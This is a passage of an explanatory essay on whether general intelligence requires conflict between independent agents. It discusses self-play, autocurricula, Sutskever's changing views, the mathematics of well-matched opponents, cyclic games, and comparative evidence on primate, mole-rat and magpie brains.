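# Does general intelligence need conflict between independent agents? The arguments, the comparison with children, and the evidence

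## What the claim says and how it could be tested

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. Some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) hold that this ability develops only, or at least best, in a learner that lives among other agents whose aims oppose its own. An agent is anything that pursues a goal, such as an animal, a person or a chess program. Agents are independent when each has its own goals and learns separately. Conflict is interaction in which agents act against each other's aims, as in a chess game or a lawsuit. A reading lesson in which teacher and pupil want the same thing is not conflict.

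The argument is that a learner improves while it meets problems it cannot yet solve. A fixed world eventually runs out of such problems, whereas an opponent who is also learning keeps supplying new ones. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a board game. One player alone places black stones on a 19 by 19 grid and tries to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge with stones, and once the player has found it there is nothing left to learn. If a second player places a white stone after each black one, the white stones get in the way and the puzzle becomes Go, which has occupied people for millennia.

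Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued for a version of the claim in a 2018 lecture. If the claim is true, a system trained alone will stay limited however much text or computing power developers give it, and anyone who wants to build general AI will have to set agents against one another. If it is false, training against opponents is at most one method among several, and developers can decide whether to use it based on cost and safety.

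### Four terms from machine learning

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and an algorithm adjusts it towards those that earn reward. As Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues point out in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024), the system generates its own data this way, but in a small, unchanging world it ends up repeating the same actions and stops learning.

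In self-play, a system trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, so its opponents are about as strong as it is. Programs trained this way have surpassed human performance in chess, Go and the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft, according to *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026).

In pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, the model learns to predict large amounts of text. It faces no opponent at this stage, although much of the text comes from people arguing with one another.

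Transfer means that training on one task improves performance on another. A Go program that became better at arithmetic by playing Go would show transfer. Without transfer, a contest produces a system that is skilled only at that contest.

### Four claims of rising strength

At least four separate claims are easy to confuse when moving from the observation that minds need company to the conclusion that they need enemies.

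The weakest version of the claim is that intelligence needs a rich environment. Leibo and colleagues describe agents that learned to navigate virtual mazes and forage over rough ground because researchers had put them in detailed 3D worlds. Such a world can be complex without containing another agent that has its own goals.

A stronger claim is that intelligence needs other minds to learn from. Alan Turing took this view in 1948, when he wrote that an isolated man develops no intellectual power. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) likewise holds that the distinctively human parts of intelligence depend on constant interaction with others. That interaction need not be hostile. Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2023), in *The SocialAI School*, draw on the psychologists Michael Tomasello and Jerome Bruner for a modern form of the claim. They want AI research to study, among other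 things, joint attention, in which two people attend to the same object together, and scaffolding, in which an adult helps a child through a task the child can't yet do alone. A father who names the dog his daughter is pointing at does both, without any conflict between them.

The next claim is that intelligence needs other agents with opposed aims. *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests* (2014) distinguishes competitive social intelligence, the capability to perform best where other agents compete for the same rewards, from cooperative social intelligence, the same capability where the other agents share the rewards. Agents can have opposed aims without fighting. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues describe a population that grows while its resources do not. The individuals that do well are those that find a source the others have neglected, so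 crowding pushes agents to explore. Each would be better off if the others went away, but none has to obstruct another.

The strongest claim is that intelligence needs open conflict, in which agents block, deceive or defeat each other. The standard example is the arms race between cheetah and gazelle, in which each gain in speed by one puts pressure on the other to get faster. Go is another example, because each player's stones obstruct the other's. *Embodied Artificial Intelligence through Distributed Adaptive Control* (2017) contains perhaps the plainest published statement of the claim. According to the paper, a "missing ingredient" in artificial systems is a world where competing populations force each other to keep adapting.

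Evidence for a weaker claim does not establish a stronger one. If children who hear more speech learn more words, that is evidence that intelligence needs other minds, but not that it needs rivals. The difference between the two claims is harder to see in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026), which argues that intelligence has always come from social organisation and calls conflict "a resource". Part of its evidence comes from reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. The paper reports that when developers reward such models only for correct answers, the models begin to write internal debates among several points of view, and that these debates account for part of their accuracy. This suggests that argument helps reasoning. But the debaters are all one model with one reward, so they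 are not independent agents and none of them gains when another loses.

Much of the literature, including work by Leibo and colleagues, credits cooperation as well as competition. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) suggests that agents that both compete and cooperate "could be crucial" for AI systems that improve themselves. If an experiment with competing teams shows a benefit, it might therefore come from cooperation between teammates rather than from competition.

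### Three places where conflict could act

Suppose that conflict does help to make minds. It could have done its work long before a particular learner began to learn.

One possible source of conflict is the evolution that shaped the learner. Leibo and colleagues cite Nicholas Humphrey's theory that human intelligence evolved mainly from the need to manipulate others within the group and so climb its hierarchy. On this account, a child is born with the results of millions of years of rivalry, even if no one ever quarrels with her. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* describes a machine version, Digital Red Queen, which evolves small programs by making them compete for survival inside a virtual machine. The Kempner Institute's *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?* reports on Harvard research into whether intelligence can emerge from the pressure to survive in an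 environment. That pressure is broader than conflict, because it can come from hunger and cold as well as from rivals.

Conflict could also affect the learner during its own lifetime, in childhood or a training run. A human example is two brothers who want the same toy. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) describes a machine example, in which one role plants bugs in software and another repairs them. The roles oppose each other but are only partly independent, because the experiments use a single model configuration for both.

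Finally, conflict could occur in the culture or text the learner learns from. A law student who reads both sides' arguments in an old case benefits from a dispute she had no part in. A language model in pretraining is in a similar position on a vast scale. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues note that human cultural evolution produced the data used to train the most intelligent algorithms, and Evans and colleagues describe language models as a product of accumulated human social cognition.

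| Where conflict could act | Human example | Machine example |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution that shaped the learner | Ancestors who outwitted rivals for rank left more descendants | Small programs evolve by competing for survival in a virtual machine |
| The learner's own childhood or training | Two brothers contend for one toy | A model plants bugs in software and then has to repair them |
| The culture or text from which it learns | A law student reads both sides of an old case | A language model learns to predict text full of disputes |

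This distinction affects how evidence should be interpreted. A capable language model that never faced an opponent in training counts against the view that each learner needs conflict of its own, but not against the view that conflict among the people who wrote its training text mattered. A defender of the claim can always fall back on this second view. But if past conflict recorded in text is enough, the claim no longer gives builders of AI a reason to set new agents against one another. The second view is also very hard to test, because nobody has a large body of text by people who never had rivals.

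Some would reply that reading about conflict is a poor substitute for being in it. *AIs and Humans with Agency* (2026) makes the related point that answering questions about society after reading vast amounts of text differs from learning one's own place in a society, which takes children many years and many mistakes. But it proposes "cooperative play" with co-workers for AI agents, so it supports the need for social interaction more than the need for conflict.

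### Two senses of general intelligence

Psychologists and AI researchers mean different things by "general intelligence", so evidence about children can mislead readers who apply it to AI.

In psychology, general intelligence mostly concerns differences among people. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the factor behind this pattern *g*. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) summarises the dominant model, the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory. This model is a hierarchy with *g* at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning, memory and processing speed below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Nearly all major IQ tests now follow it.

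In AI, "general intelligence" refers to the breadth of what one system can do. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the threshold for artificial general intelligence (AGI) at the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and it adapts psychologists' test batteries to measure how close a model comes. Such borrowing from psychology is fairly new. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes it as surprising that the AI debate has gone on so long with so little reference to research on human intelligence. AI researchers also disagree among themselves. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart sort the existing definitions into a taxonomy and find that they rest on incompatible values and assumptions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) states that existing benchmarks fail to cover the full breadth of human cognition.

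An IQ score is a position within a population. Test makers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so a score of 80 puts a person above about 9 per cent of the population. Somebody with that score is at a real disadvantage at school and at work, but can speak a language, recognise hundreds of faces, follow the plot of a film, pick up a new card game and find another way home when the road is closed. Judged by breadth, that person has a great deal of general intelligence. If some feature of upbringing lowers children's IQ by 20 points, it does harm, and its opposite may well be helpful, but the finding does not show that general intelligence needs that opposite to develop. Extreme cases need separate treatment, because a child who never acquires language has lost breadth as well as rank.

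### Necessary, sufficient or helpful

If conflict between independent agents is necessary for general intelligence, general intelligence cannot occur without it. A single clear counterexample would refute this claim, such as a person or machine with broad abilities and no conflict in its history, or at least none in the place where conflict is supposed to act. People could still dispute such an example by denying that the abilities are broad enough or by looking for an overlooked opponent in the training.

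However much conflict human history contains, it cannot prove that general intelligence needs conflict. Rivalry could have been indispensable to how humans became intelligent even if another route does not require it. Humans are our only example of a species that reached this level, so we cannot tell from them how many routes exist.

In its simplest form, the claim that conflict is sufficient for general intelligence means that conflict always produces it, so a single case of conflict without general intelligence refutes the claim. There are many such cases. Cheetahs and gazelles have raced each other for a very long time, and neither has developed general intelligence. Among machines, DeepMind's AlphaGo, which learned partly by self-play, became stronger at Go than any human but could do nothing else. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) reports a well-known classification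 that separates performance from generality and places AlphaGo under "Virtuoso Narrow AI". A more careful version of the claim would say that conflict is sufficient when the learner and its world are already rich enough, and the main question would then be what counts as rich enough.

A condition is helpful if it makes the result more likely, faster or better. No single case can refute the claim that conflict is helpful. A machine that became broadly able without opponents might have done better with them, and a machine that stayed narrow despite constant conflict might have been even narrower without it. Evidence against the claim would be a series of fair comparisons in which learners with opponents gain nothing over learners without them. Such comparisons are hard to arrange. Both groups need the same starting point and the same amount of training. The group without opponents also needs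 challenges that are as varied and as well matched to its ability, or a benefit of variety will look like a benefit of conflict. Both groups must then be tested on tasks that neither trained on. *SPADE* (2026), which presents a self-play method for language models, gives the goal of general capability across open-ended problems as one reason why such work is harder than training a program for one game.

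*An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (Ye, Tao and Jaques, 2025) describes a simulated world that suits part of this purpose. Several self-interested agents pursue their own goals in it, and they can learn from experts, share tools and join forces against common enemies. Ye and colleagues use it to study what agents gain from the presence of experts, and whether they benefit from cooperation or from competition. By varying these one at a time, an experimenter could tell whether a gain came from a teacher, an ally or a rival. To learn about general intelligence, the experimenter would then have to test the agents on different tasks outside that world.

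## Why rivals might be needed: the theoretical arguments and the replies

The idea that people need opponents to develop their minds is much older than computing. In *Idea for a Universal History with a Cosmopolitan Aim* (1784), Immanuel Kant argued that nature uses antagonism between people to bring out their abilities. He started from the premise that nature intends every creature's capacities to develop fully, and that human reason can do so only over many generations because one life is too short. He also held that people have an "unsocial sociability", meaning that they seek company, but each wants to arrange everything to suit himself and expects the others to resist. Kant thought this resistance rouses people from laziness, and that ambition, greed and the love of power then drive them to win a place among neighbours they can hardly bear but cannot do without. In perfect harmony, he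 thought, people would be as gentle as the sheep they herded, and their talents would never develop.

Kant wanted antagonism to be limited by law. He compared a society under law to a forest, where trees grow tall and straight because each has to reach past the others for light. His conclusion depends on nature having intentions. Few scientists would now accept that premise, so a modern version of the argument needs another explanation of how rivalry produces ability.

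The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey proposed an evolutionary argument in *The Social Function of Intellect* (1976). He reasoned that because intelligence has drawbacks, natural selection will not maintain more of it than an animal uses. Yet monkeys and apes can solve laboratory puzzles far harder than anything that finding food seems to require. Humphrey suggested that they need the extra intelligence to deal with each other. Unlike food, a rival changes its plans in response to what an ape does, so an ape that wants to get the better of its companions has to think several moves ahead, as in chess. Clever apes leave more offspring, so the next generation is cleverer on average and each ape faces harder competition. He concluded that social life, more than the search for food, drove the evolution of primate intelligence. Biologists have since tested this theory by comparing brains across species.

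Humphrey also gave cooperation a large role. He argued that primates live in groups because the young need years of protection and learn skills from their elders, and that intelligence lets individuals pursue their own interests without breaking up the group. He also speculated about how social intelligence might become general by transferring to other problems. People apply social habits of thought to things that are not social, such as when they bargain with the weather through prayer, and some of these mistakes may have led to useful discoveries.

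The underlying process is the arms race, which Richard Dawkins and John Krebs analysed in *Arms races between and within species* (1979). Foxes and rabbits can both keep getting faster without either becoming more successful against the other. Selection for speed acts more strongly on the rabbit, because a rabbit that is caught dies, while a fox that fails to catch it only misses a meal.

An arms race improves whatever ability decides the contest, which for foxes and rabbits is mostly running. Humphrey's theory therefore requires that intelligence decide contests within a primate group. An argument about general intelligence also requires that intelligence developed by competing with rivals be useful for other things.

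### How one agent's solution becomes another's problem

Leibo and colleagues brought these ideas into machine learning with the concept of an autocurriculum, a sequence of challenges that learners produce by adapting to one another, without a teacher designing it.

When one rival learns something new, the other can face a new problem even if nothing else has changed. Suppose that Anna and Ben play tennis every week. Ben stands close to the baseline to return serve, and Anna develops a high, wide serve that he cannot reach from there. The court and the rules are the same as before, but Ben now has to learn to stand further back. That leaves space in front of him, so Anna learns to run to the net and volley. Ben then has to learn to lob the ball over her head.

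Ben must work out that a lob is the right choice and also learn to hit one. Leibo and colleagues separate the strategy from the skill of carrying it out because one player's change of strategy can require the other to learn a new skill through long practice.

This process has been called "exploration by exploitation". A lone reinforcement learner usually has to trade off trying new actions against repeating those that already earn reward. Rivals such as Anna and Ben never have to decide to experiment. Each tries to win, and has to find new ways of winning because the other learns to counter the old ones. OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment is the best-known attempt to produce such a sequence of strategies and counter-strategies with machines.

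Leibo and colleagues argue that cooperation generates autocurricula as well. Ten herders who share a pasture, for example, will overgraze it, because each gains by adding a cow while the damage falls on all ten. They can agree to fine offenders, but then somebody has to watch the pasture and collect the fines, and each herder would rather leave that to the others. If they hire a watchman, somebody has to check that he takes no bribes. Each solution creates another problem one level up, and the problems become broader and more complicated. The herders' aims partly clash and partly agree, so the example is evidence for mixed motives rather than for pure cooperation or pure conflict.

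An autocurriculum keeps getting harder only if the game has room for new strategies, according to Leibo and colleagues. In a small game the players soon reach an equilibrium, a state in which neither can gain by changing what it does. Go and chess seem large enough to keep producing new strategies. The learners also have to remember how to beat earlier opponents. A program that trains only against its latest version can forget this, and then old tricks start working against it again. Successful self-play systems therefore usually keep a varied collection of past opponents. Some forgetting does no harm. AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that learned entirely from self-play, rediscovered several standard sequences that human experts use and later dropped some of them for new variations.

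Their explanation of why humans went so much further than other animals also depends on memory. Rivalry alone can't explain the difference, because it exists throughout the animal kingdom. Unlike other animals, humans have a very long cultural memory, which lets each generation build on the inventions of the last. A larger population competes more for resources and therefore invents more. It is also less likely to lose a craft when one master dies, and the inventions it keeps let it grow further.

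Leibo and colleagues describe another feedback loop, in which aggression falls. Small societies punished violent members, sometimes by killing them, and over many generations people became less aggressive. Greater tolerance of strangers may have given people more chances to communicate better and eventually develop language, which made it easier to agree on whom to punish. If this is right, part of the human advantage came from suppressing one kind of conflict.

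Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, including Leibo, later adapted the case to large language models, which had become the leading systems. They argue that because these models absorb data faster than people create it, the supply of new data comes to limit progress. For example, they say, an algorithm trained on everything people knew before the double-slit experiment, which revealed the wave behaviour of light, would have had no way to predict the result. (Wave theories of light already existed and might have given it a hint.) A model cannot simply train on its own output either, because rare cases tend to disappear from the data and the model gets worse. Other agents provide new data by changing what each learner experiences.

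But the same article concludes that arms races alone are limited. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the range of strategies worth using shrinks as the players improve. Eventually only a small set remains, which beat one another in a cycle, and the players stop having new experiences. The article considers larger groups more promising, where agents can also form alliances, imitate each other and pass on knowledge through language. But it warns that if a group becomes so well coordinated that it acts like a single organism, its members may lose abilities, as in the specialised castes of social insects, which have smaller brains. Each mechanism the article proposes has had only partial success in machines so far, and nobody had yet carried out its recommendation to combine them all.

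### Sutskever in 2018 and in 2025

The most ambitious version of the argument comes from Sutskever's 2018 lecture at MIT, *OpenAI Meta-Learning and Self-Play*. He began by asking what task researchers should train a system on if they want it to be truly intelligent. In self-play, nobody has to choose a task, because the agents make the environment difficult for each other. He showed a film of an iguana escaping from snakes and said that such an arms race could drive development "potentially without bound".

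Sutskever argued that a learner needs to win sometimes and lose sometimes, and that the evenly matched opponents of self-play ensure this. Self-play also produces more games to learn from with every extra hour of computing, so developers do not have to collect examples from people. Sutskever pointed to OpenAI's program for the one-on-one version of Dota 2, which went from random moves to beating the world champion in about five months. He expected processors to get much faster, which would make this way of producing data more valuable.

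Sutskever's argument about evolution resembles Humphrey's. The human brain has grown quickly over the past two million years, and Sutskever theorized that this happened once a person's standing in the tribe mattered more for survival than lions and tigers did, because a slightly larger brain is useful when the main difficulty in life is other creatures with large brains. As support, he mentioned that apes and some social birds have evolved similar abilities despite very different brains.

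He then concluded that a successful version of the approach should produce a society of agents with language, negotiation, trade, politics and a justice system. If fully general intelligence can emerge in such a society, and if progress is as fast as it was in Dota, the agents' competence should rise very rapidly. He called this speculative. The first condition is close to what he needed to prove, and the second extrapolates from one video game.

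Sutskever acknowledged that the biggest unanswered question was how to get agents from a self-play environment to solve useful tasks that people set from outside. Asked about cooperative games, he predicted that cooperation would become the winning strategy in any sufficiently open-ended game. He also told another questioner that simply training larger and deeper language models, a method that involves no opponents, would go "surprisingly far".

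Late in 2025, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever why nobody had publicly proposed a version of this self-play that worked with language models. Sutskever replied that self-play had interested him because it creates models from computation without data. But he called the old form, in which agents compete with one another, "too narrow". He said it develops skill in negotiation, conflict, strategy and some kinds of social behaviour, and is useful to people who want those skills.

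Sutskever thought the idea had survived in other forms. In debate, models argue against each other and a judge decides between them. In prover-verifier training, one model produces a solution and another looks for errors in it. Language models that act as judges can also earn reward for finding mistakes. He described these as related adversarial set-ups. He also said that current models resemble each other because developers pretrain them on much the same data. He thought competition might produce more diverse approaches, because an agent that can see what its rivals are trying has a reason to try something else.

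This is a considerable retreat from the idea that a society of agents gives rise to general intelligence. One researcher changing his mind, even a prominent one, does not refute the earlier argument, but he did so because he doubted its missing premise about transfer. Practice against rivals makes an agent good at dealing with rivals, and he no longer expected that skill to transfer to everything else.

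### What a well-matched opponent can teach

Sutskever's point about the level opponent is the easiest to check with arithmetic. In the lecture he said that a reinforcement learner changes its behaviour when a result surprises it, that is, when the result differs from what it expected. Count a win as 1 and a loss as 0, and suppose that a player wins with probability p. Her expected score is p. A win exceeds it by 1 − p and a loss falls short of it by p. The average squared surprise is then

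p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

This quantity is the variance of the result, which gives a rough measure of how much one game can teach. It peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5 and falls to 0.0475, less than a fifth as much, when p is 0.95 or 0.05. By this measure, a player learns equally little per game from winning nearly every time, as a champion might, or losing nearly every time, as a beginner might.

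The same expression appears in the Elo model of chess ratings. In that model, the probability of winning, p, follows an S-shaped curve as the difference between two players' ratings changes, and the slope of the curve is proportional to p(1 − p). The curve is nearly flat when one player is much stronger, so playing slightly better hardly changes the chance of winning. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, find that if Elo's model holds, training against a much weaker fixed opponent gives the learner no useful signal.

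Three hypothetical learners start at the same level and improve at the same rate. One always plays an opponent who does not improve, one plays a rival who improves in step with her, and one has no opponent but uses a program that picks tasks she currently solves half the time. On the chess rating scale, winning 95 per cent of games corresponds to a lead of about 510 points, if draws are ignored.

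| Learner's improvement since the start | Fixed opponent | Rival who improves in step | Program that picks tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| About 510 points | 0.0475 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| About 1,020 points | 0.0028 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The learner soon has almost nothing left to learn from the fixed opponent. But the improving rival gives exactly the same signal as the task-picking program. A girl who practises algebra with software that gives her harder problems whenever the current ones become easy is like the learner in the last column, and nobody is trying to defeat her. The level-opponent argument therefore supports adaptive difficulty, and an opponent is only one way of providing it.

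Variance also has a weakness as a measure of learning. A fair coin toss has a variance of 0.25, but practice won't help anyone predict it. A task has to be uncertain for the learner, and effort has to reduce that uncertainty. Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022), in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, give conditions for a good training task, none of which involves an opponent. The learner must not already do the task perfectly, she must be able to improve at it efficiently, and its solution must not contradict the solutions to her other tasks. They also warn that a learner who seeks uncertainty can get stuck on pure chance.

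### Where do new tasks come from?

A defender of rivals can reply that the example took the task-picking program's supply of tasks for granted. If the program draws on a bank of 10,000 algebra problems, the girl will eventually be able to solve them all, and the program will have no problem left that she solves half the time. The third column of the table would then fall towards zero, as the first does, but later. A rival needs no such bank, because every improvement he makes gives her a new problem.

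The strongest part of the case for rivals is the difficulty of inventing enough training environments, which Leibo and colleagues call "the problem problem". Building environments by hand, like designing video games, takes so much labour that it limits research. Jiang and colleagues agree that training environments are a limit. They argue that a program that adjusts the settings of one simulator can improve a learner for some time, but progress eventually levels off because the simulator can represent only a certain range of tasks.

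Rivals have a similar limit, however. Two Go players can keep setting each other new problems indefinitely, but all of them will be about Go, because an opponent only varies the tasks within the rules. Rivalry would push the players to learn arithmetic or cookery only in a world where those skills helped somebody to win. Supporters of the claim have such a world in mind when they talk about societies of agents, but then much of the agents' general ability would come from the richness of that world, and it is hard to say how much would come from the rivalry.

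### Rivals who change without improving

The reply also assumes that a changing opponent brings new problems, which is false in rock-paper-scissors. A program that trains by self-play might start by always playing rock. The next version learns to beat it by playing paper, the version after that plays scissors, and the one after that plays rock again. After 300 rounds of training, the program is back where it started and still loses to paper. If both players choose at random, each wins half of the games that are not draws, so the variance of those results stays at 0.25 and neither player has anything to learn.

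Balduzzi and colleagues show that this is a general problem. They prove that every symmetric zero-sum game, in which both players have the same options, is the sum of two parts. In the transitive part, each agent has a level of strength, and the stronger agent does better. In the cyclic part, an agent's wins against some opponents are balanced by losses to others, so there is no overall strength to increase. Few real games are purely transitive or purely cyclic. Self-play works well when the transitive part dominates, because an agent that learns to beat its latest opponent has become better in general. When cycles matter, learning to beat that opponent may make the agent worse against the rest.

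One of the games they used for experiments was Colonel Blotto. In their version, two players each divide 10 coins among three areas. Whoever puts more coins in an area wins it, and the player who wins more areas wins the game. A division of 5, 5 and 0 beats 4, 4 and 2, and 6, 3 and 1 beats 5, 5 and 0, but 4, 4 and 2 beats 6, 3 and 1. The players could keep switching among these three divisions indefinitely, and each switch would look like progress to the player who made it.

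Balduzzi and colleagues compared self-play with three methods that build up a population of agents. Their new method trains each of the effective agents in the population against the opponents it already beats or ties, so that each develops its particular strengths. This method did best at a range of computing budgets, both in Blotto and in a related game in which players place servers to attract customers. Self-play did worst when the comparison used only its final agent. When the researchers kept every agent self-play had produced, it still came last in the server game, though by a smaller margin, and in Blotto it slightly outperformed two of the population methods. So part of self-play's weakness came from discarding its earlier agents.

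They also tried the reverse of their method on rock-paper-scissors, training each agent against the opponents that beat it. This made the population less varied, even though each agent was working on its weaknesses. Rock trained against paper becomes more like scissors, paper trained against scissors becomes more like rock, and the differences between the agents shrink.

The most successful method in the experiments also consisted of agents competing, so these results do not count against competition as such. They show that competition needs some arrangement for memory and variety to produce progress. Even the best population consisted of agents for dividing up coins or placing servers. The experiments measured how well the agents played the game and did not test whether anything they had learned was useful outside it.

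### Exploration as the missing ingredient

Jiang and colleagues start from much the same difficulty as the supporters of rivalry but reach a different conclusion. They call one model more general than another over a set of tasks if it reaches an acceptable standard on more of them and does at least as well on every task where the other reaches that standard. An "increasingly general intelligence" is a system that keeps improving in this sense. In their view, such a system arises if and only if it explores without limit, meaning it continually finds new and useful things to learn from.

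Their example of insufficient exploration is a virtual assistant that shops online. It finds some good prices on Amazon, so it visits Amazon more often. Its developers retrain it on the pages it has visited, so it becomes better at using Amazon than other shops and eventually stops visiting the others. A competing shopper might disrupt this habit by buying the bargains first, but a developer could also disrupt it by sending the assistant to unfamiliar shops.

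Jiang and colleagues propose a search for new tasks that does this deliberately. The search scores a candidate task higher if the learner can improve at it and if it differs from earlier tasks, and lower if it is far removed from things people care about. They call the last condition grounding, and they include it because endless novelty is easy to produce and often useless. They point out that an agent could improve forever at the computer game Minecraft and still nobody could trust it to drive a car. The same is true of an agent that improves forever against rivals. They suggest the internet as a domain that is both rich and connected to human concerns.

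Jiang and colleagues' framework includes rivalry as one option among many. They describe a game between a teacher program that sets tasks and a student program that attempts them. If the teacher earns the same reward whatever happens, it sets tasks at random. Researchers can also reward the teacher for the student's regret, which is how far the student's score falls short of the best possible score. Teacher and student are then full opponents, since one gains what the other loses. But the teacher earns nothing by setting an impossible task, because even a perfect player would score zero and the regret would be zero too. Other rewards produce other sequences of tasks, and Jiang and colleagues count an infinite range of them. A developer can make the teacher hostile, indifferent or helpful, and the theory alone does not show which will work best.

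Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no complete solution, that nobody knows whether present models can keep inventing tasks indefinitely, and that there is no agreed way to measure open-ended learning. Their "if and only if" claim is also stronger than their argument supports. They show that a learner with nothing new to learn will stop improving, but not how soon this happens. A system that stopped only after mastering most of what people do would already be generally intelligent by ordinary standards.

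Richard Ngo, who writes on AI safety, treated this as a question about training environments in *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* (2020). Under his "easy paths hypothesis", many environments lead a suitable learner to general intelligence because they reward general ability and each small step towards it. Rivals may then speed up learning, but they aren't necessary. Under his "hard paths hypothesis", such environments are rare, and most learners develop only a set of narrow skills that work well enough, unless special features of the environment push them further. Rivals might be one such feature. Ngo mentioned multi-agent autocurricula as a possibility, along with realistic simulations and certain kinds of human feedback. Somebody who accepts the hard paths hypothesis therefore still needs a separate reason to think that the missing feature is conflict.

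## Evidence from comparing species and modelling evolution

Evolution is the only process that has produced human intelligence, so biologists' explanations of large brains are a natural place to look for evidence on whether general intelligence needs conflict. Biologists cannot rerun human evolution with fewer rivals, so they compare living species to see which ways of life go with large brains and build mathematical models of how large brains might have evolved.

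### Two social explanations of large brains

Humphrey's argument that primates need intelligence mainly to deal with each other developed into two hypotheses, and only one of them depends on conflict.

The more combative hypothesis takes its name from Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten's book *Machiavellian Intelligence* (1988). It holds that large brains evolved because they help animals manipulate others, avoid manipulation and form alliances against rivals. A young monkey that finds a banana, for instance, may do better to leave it alone until a stronger monkey has gone. The hypothesis predicts larger brains in species whose members scheme more. Byrne and Nadia Corp reported such a pattern in 2004, with more frequent deception in primate species that have a larger neocortex, the outer layer of the mammalian brain.

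The anthropologist Robin Dunbar's social brain hypothesis holds that a large brain lets an animal keep track of many relationships, and it predicts that species in larger stable groups will have larger brains. In *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, Dunbar and Shultz (2017) propose that animals solve ecological problems by cooperating, for example by watching for predators together, and that they need big brains to hold the necessary group together. On this account, conflict is mostly an obstacle. Animals that feed in the same place get in each other's way, and they have to settle their quarrels if the group is to last.

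Researchers usually measure group size as the average number of animals in a species' groups. Brain size is harder to compare, because large animals have large brains regardless of how they use them. To correct for this, Dunbar divided the volume of the neocortex by the volume of the rest of the brain, so a brain of 90 millilitres with 60 millilitres of neocortex would have a ratio of 2. Another measure, the encephalization quotient, divides an animal's brain size by the size expected for a mammal of its body size. The human quotient is almost 6.

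### Do groups or diets predict primate brains?

*Neocortex size as a constraint on group size in primates* (Dunbar, 1992) compared primates' neocortex volume with their group size and ecology. Group size rose with the relative size of the neocortex, but the ecological variables showed no such relationship. Dunbar concluded that the number of neurons in the neocortex limits how many relationships an animal can follow at once. He later extended this relationship between neocortex and group size to humans, which gave a group size of about 150 people.

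Several studies have found the same correlation, but *'Dunbar's number' deconstructed* points out that most of them used the same brain data, and that other studies found no significant relationship. Reanalysing the same data can show whether the statistics are sound, but not whether the pattern would appear in new animals.

Alex DeCasien, Scott Williams and James Higham reached a different conclusion in their 2017 paper, *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*. The usual explanation for a link with diet is that fruit is harder to find than leaves, so a fruit-eater has to remember where the trees are and when their fruit ripens. Fruit also supplies more of the energy that a large brain uses. But *Whatever you want* notes that cause and effect could run the other way, with primates having to seek richer food because their brains had grown for some other reason.

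Later analyses mostly support a role for both food and social life in the evolution of primate brains. *Why big brains?*, which used an updated family tree of primates, found diet in every one of its best-fitting models, but also found links between brain volume and two measures of sociality. *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues, 2022) reached the conclusion in its title using methods that estimate the effects of adaptation and shared ancestry together. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions to social and foraging challenges in primates* tested 11 features of primate life. The distance a species travels each day, a rough measure of how hard it is to find food, clearly predicted the size of the whole brain and of two regions at the front. Population density, a rough measure of social difficulty, was about as strong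 a predictor as distance for one of those regions, a weaker predictor for the whole brain, and not a significant predictor for the other region.

Dunbar and Shultz object to treating group size and diet as competing explanations, because in their hypothesis living in a group is a way to solve an ecological problem. The objection is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, since a strong link with diet no longer counts against it. The full title of *Whatever you want* calls inconsistent results in this field "the rule, not the exception".

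Even if the evidence clearly favoured group size over other explanations, it would not settle whether intelligence needs conflict, because group size does not separate conflict from cooperation and learning. A baboon in a troop of 60 has more rivals than one in a troop of 10, but it also has more allies and more animals to learn from.

African mole-rats, rodents that live underground, offer a comparison that bears more directly on conflict. Some species are solitary, while others form colonies in which most members help to raise the young of a few. *Sociality does not drive the evolution of large brains in eusocial African mole-rats* measured brain volumes and counted neurons. Solitary species tended to have larger brains and more neurons in the forebrain, although they also had larger bodies. Relative neocortex size fell as group size rose. The paper suggests that group living selects strongly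 for larger brains only when it comes with Machiavellian interactions. This explanation would fit the combative hypothesis, but it was offered after the result. Testing it would require comparing species that live in similar groups but differ in how much their members scheme against each other.

### Magpies that grow up in larger groups

Comparing individuals of one species avoids some of these difficulties. Benjamin Ashton, Amanda Ridley and colleagues (2018) tested wild Australian magpies in Perth. *Smarter through group living?* (Smulders, 2018) gives the sample as 56 birds from 14 groups. In four tests, each bird had to reach food by a detour, learn which colour of lid meant food, relearn this when the colours were swapped, and remember which of several wells held food. Birds that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, much as people do on IQ tests.

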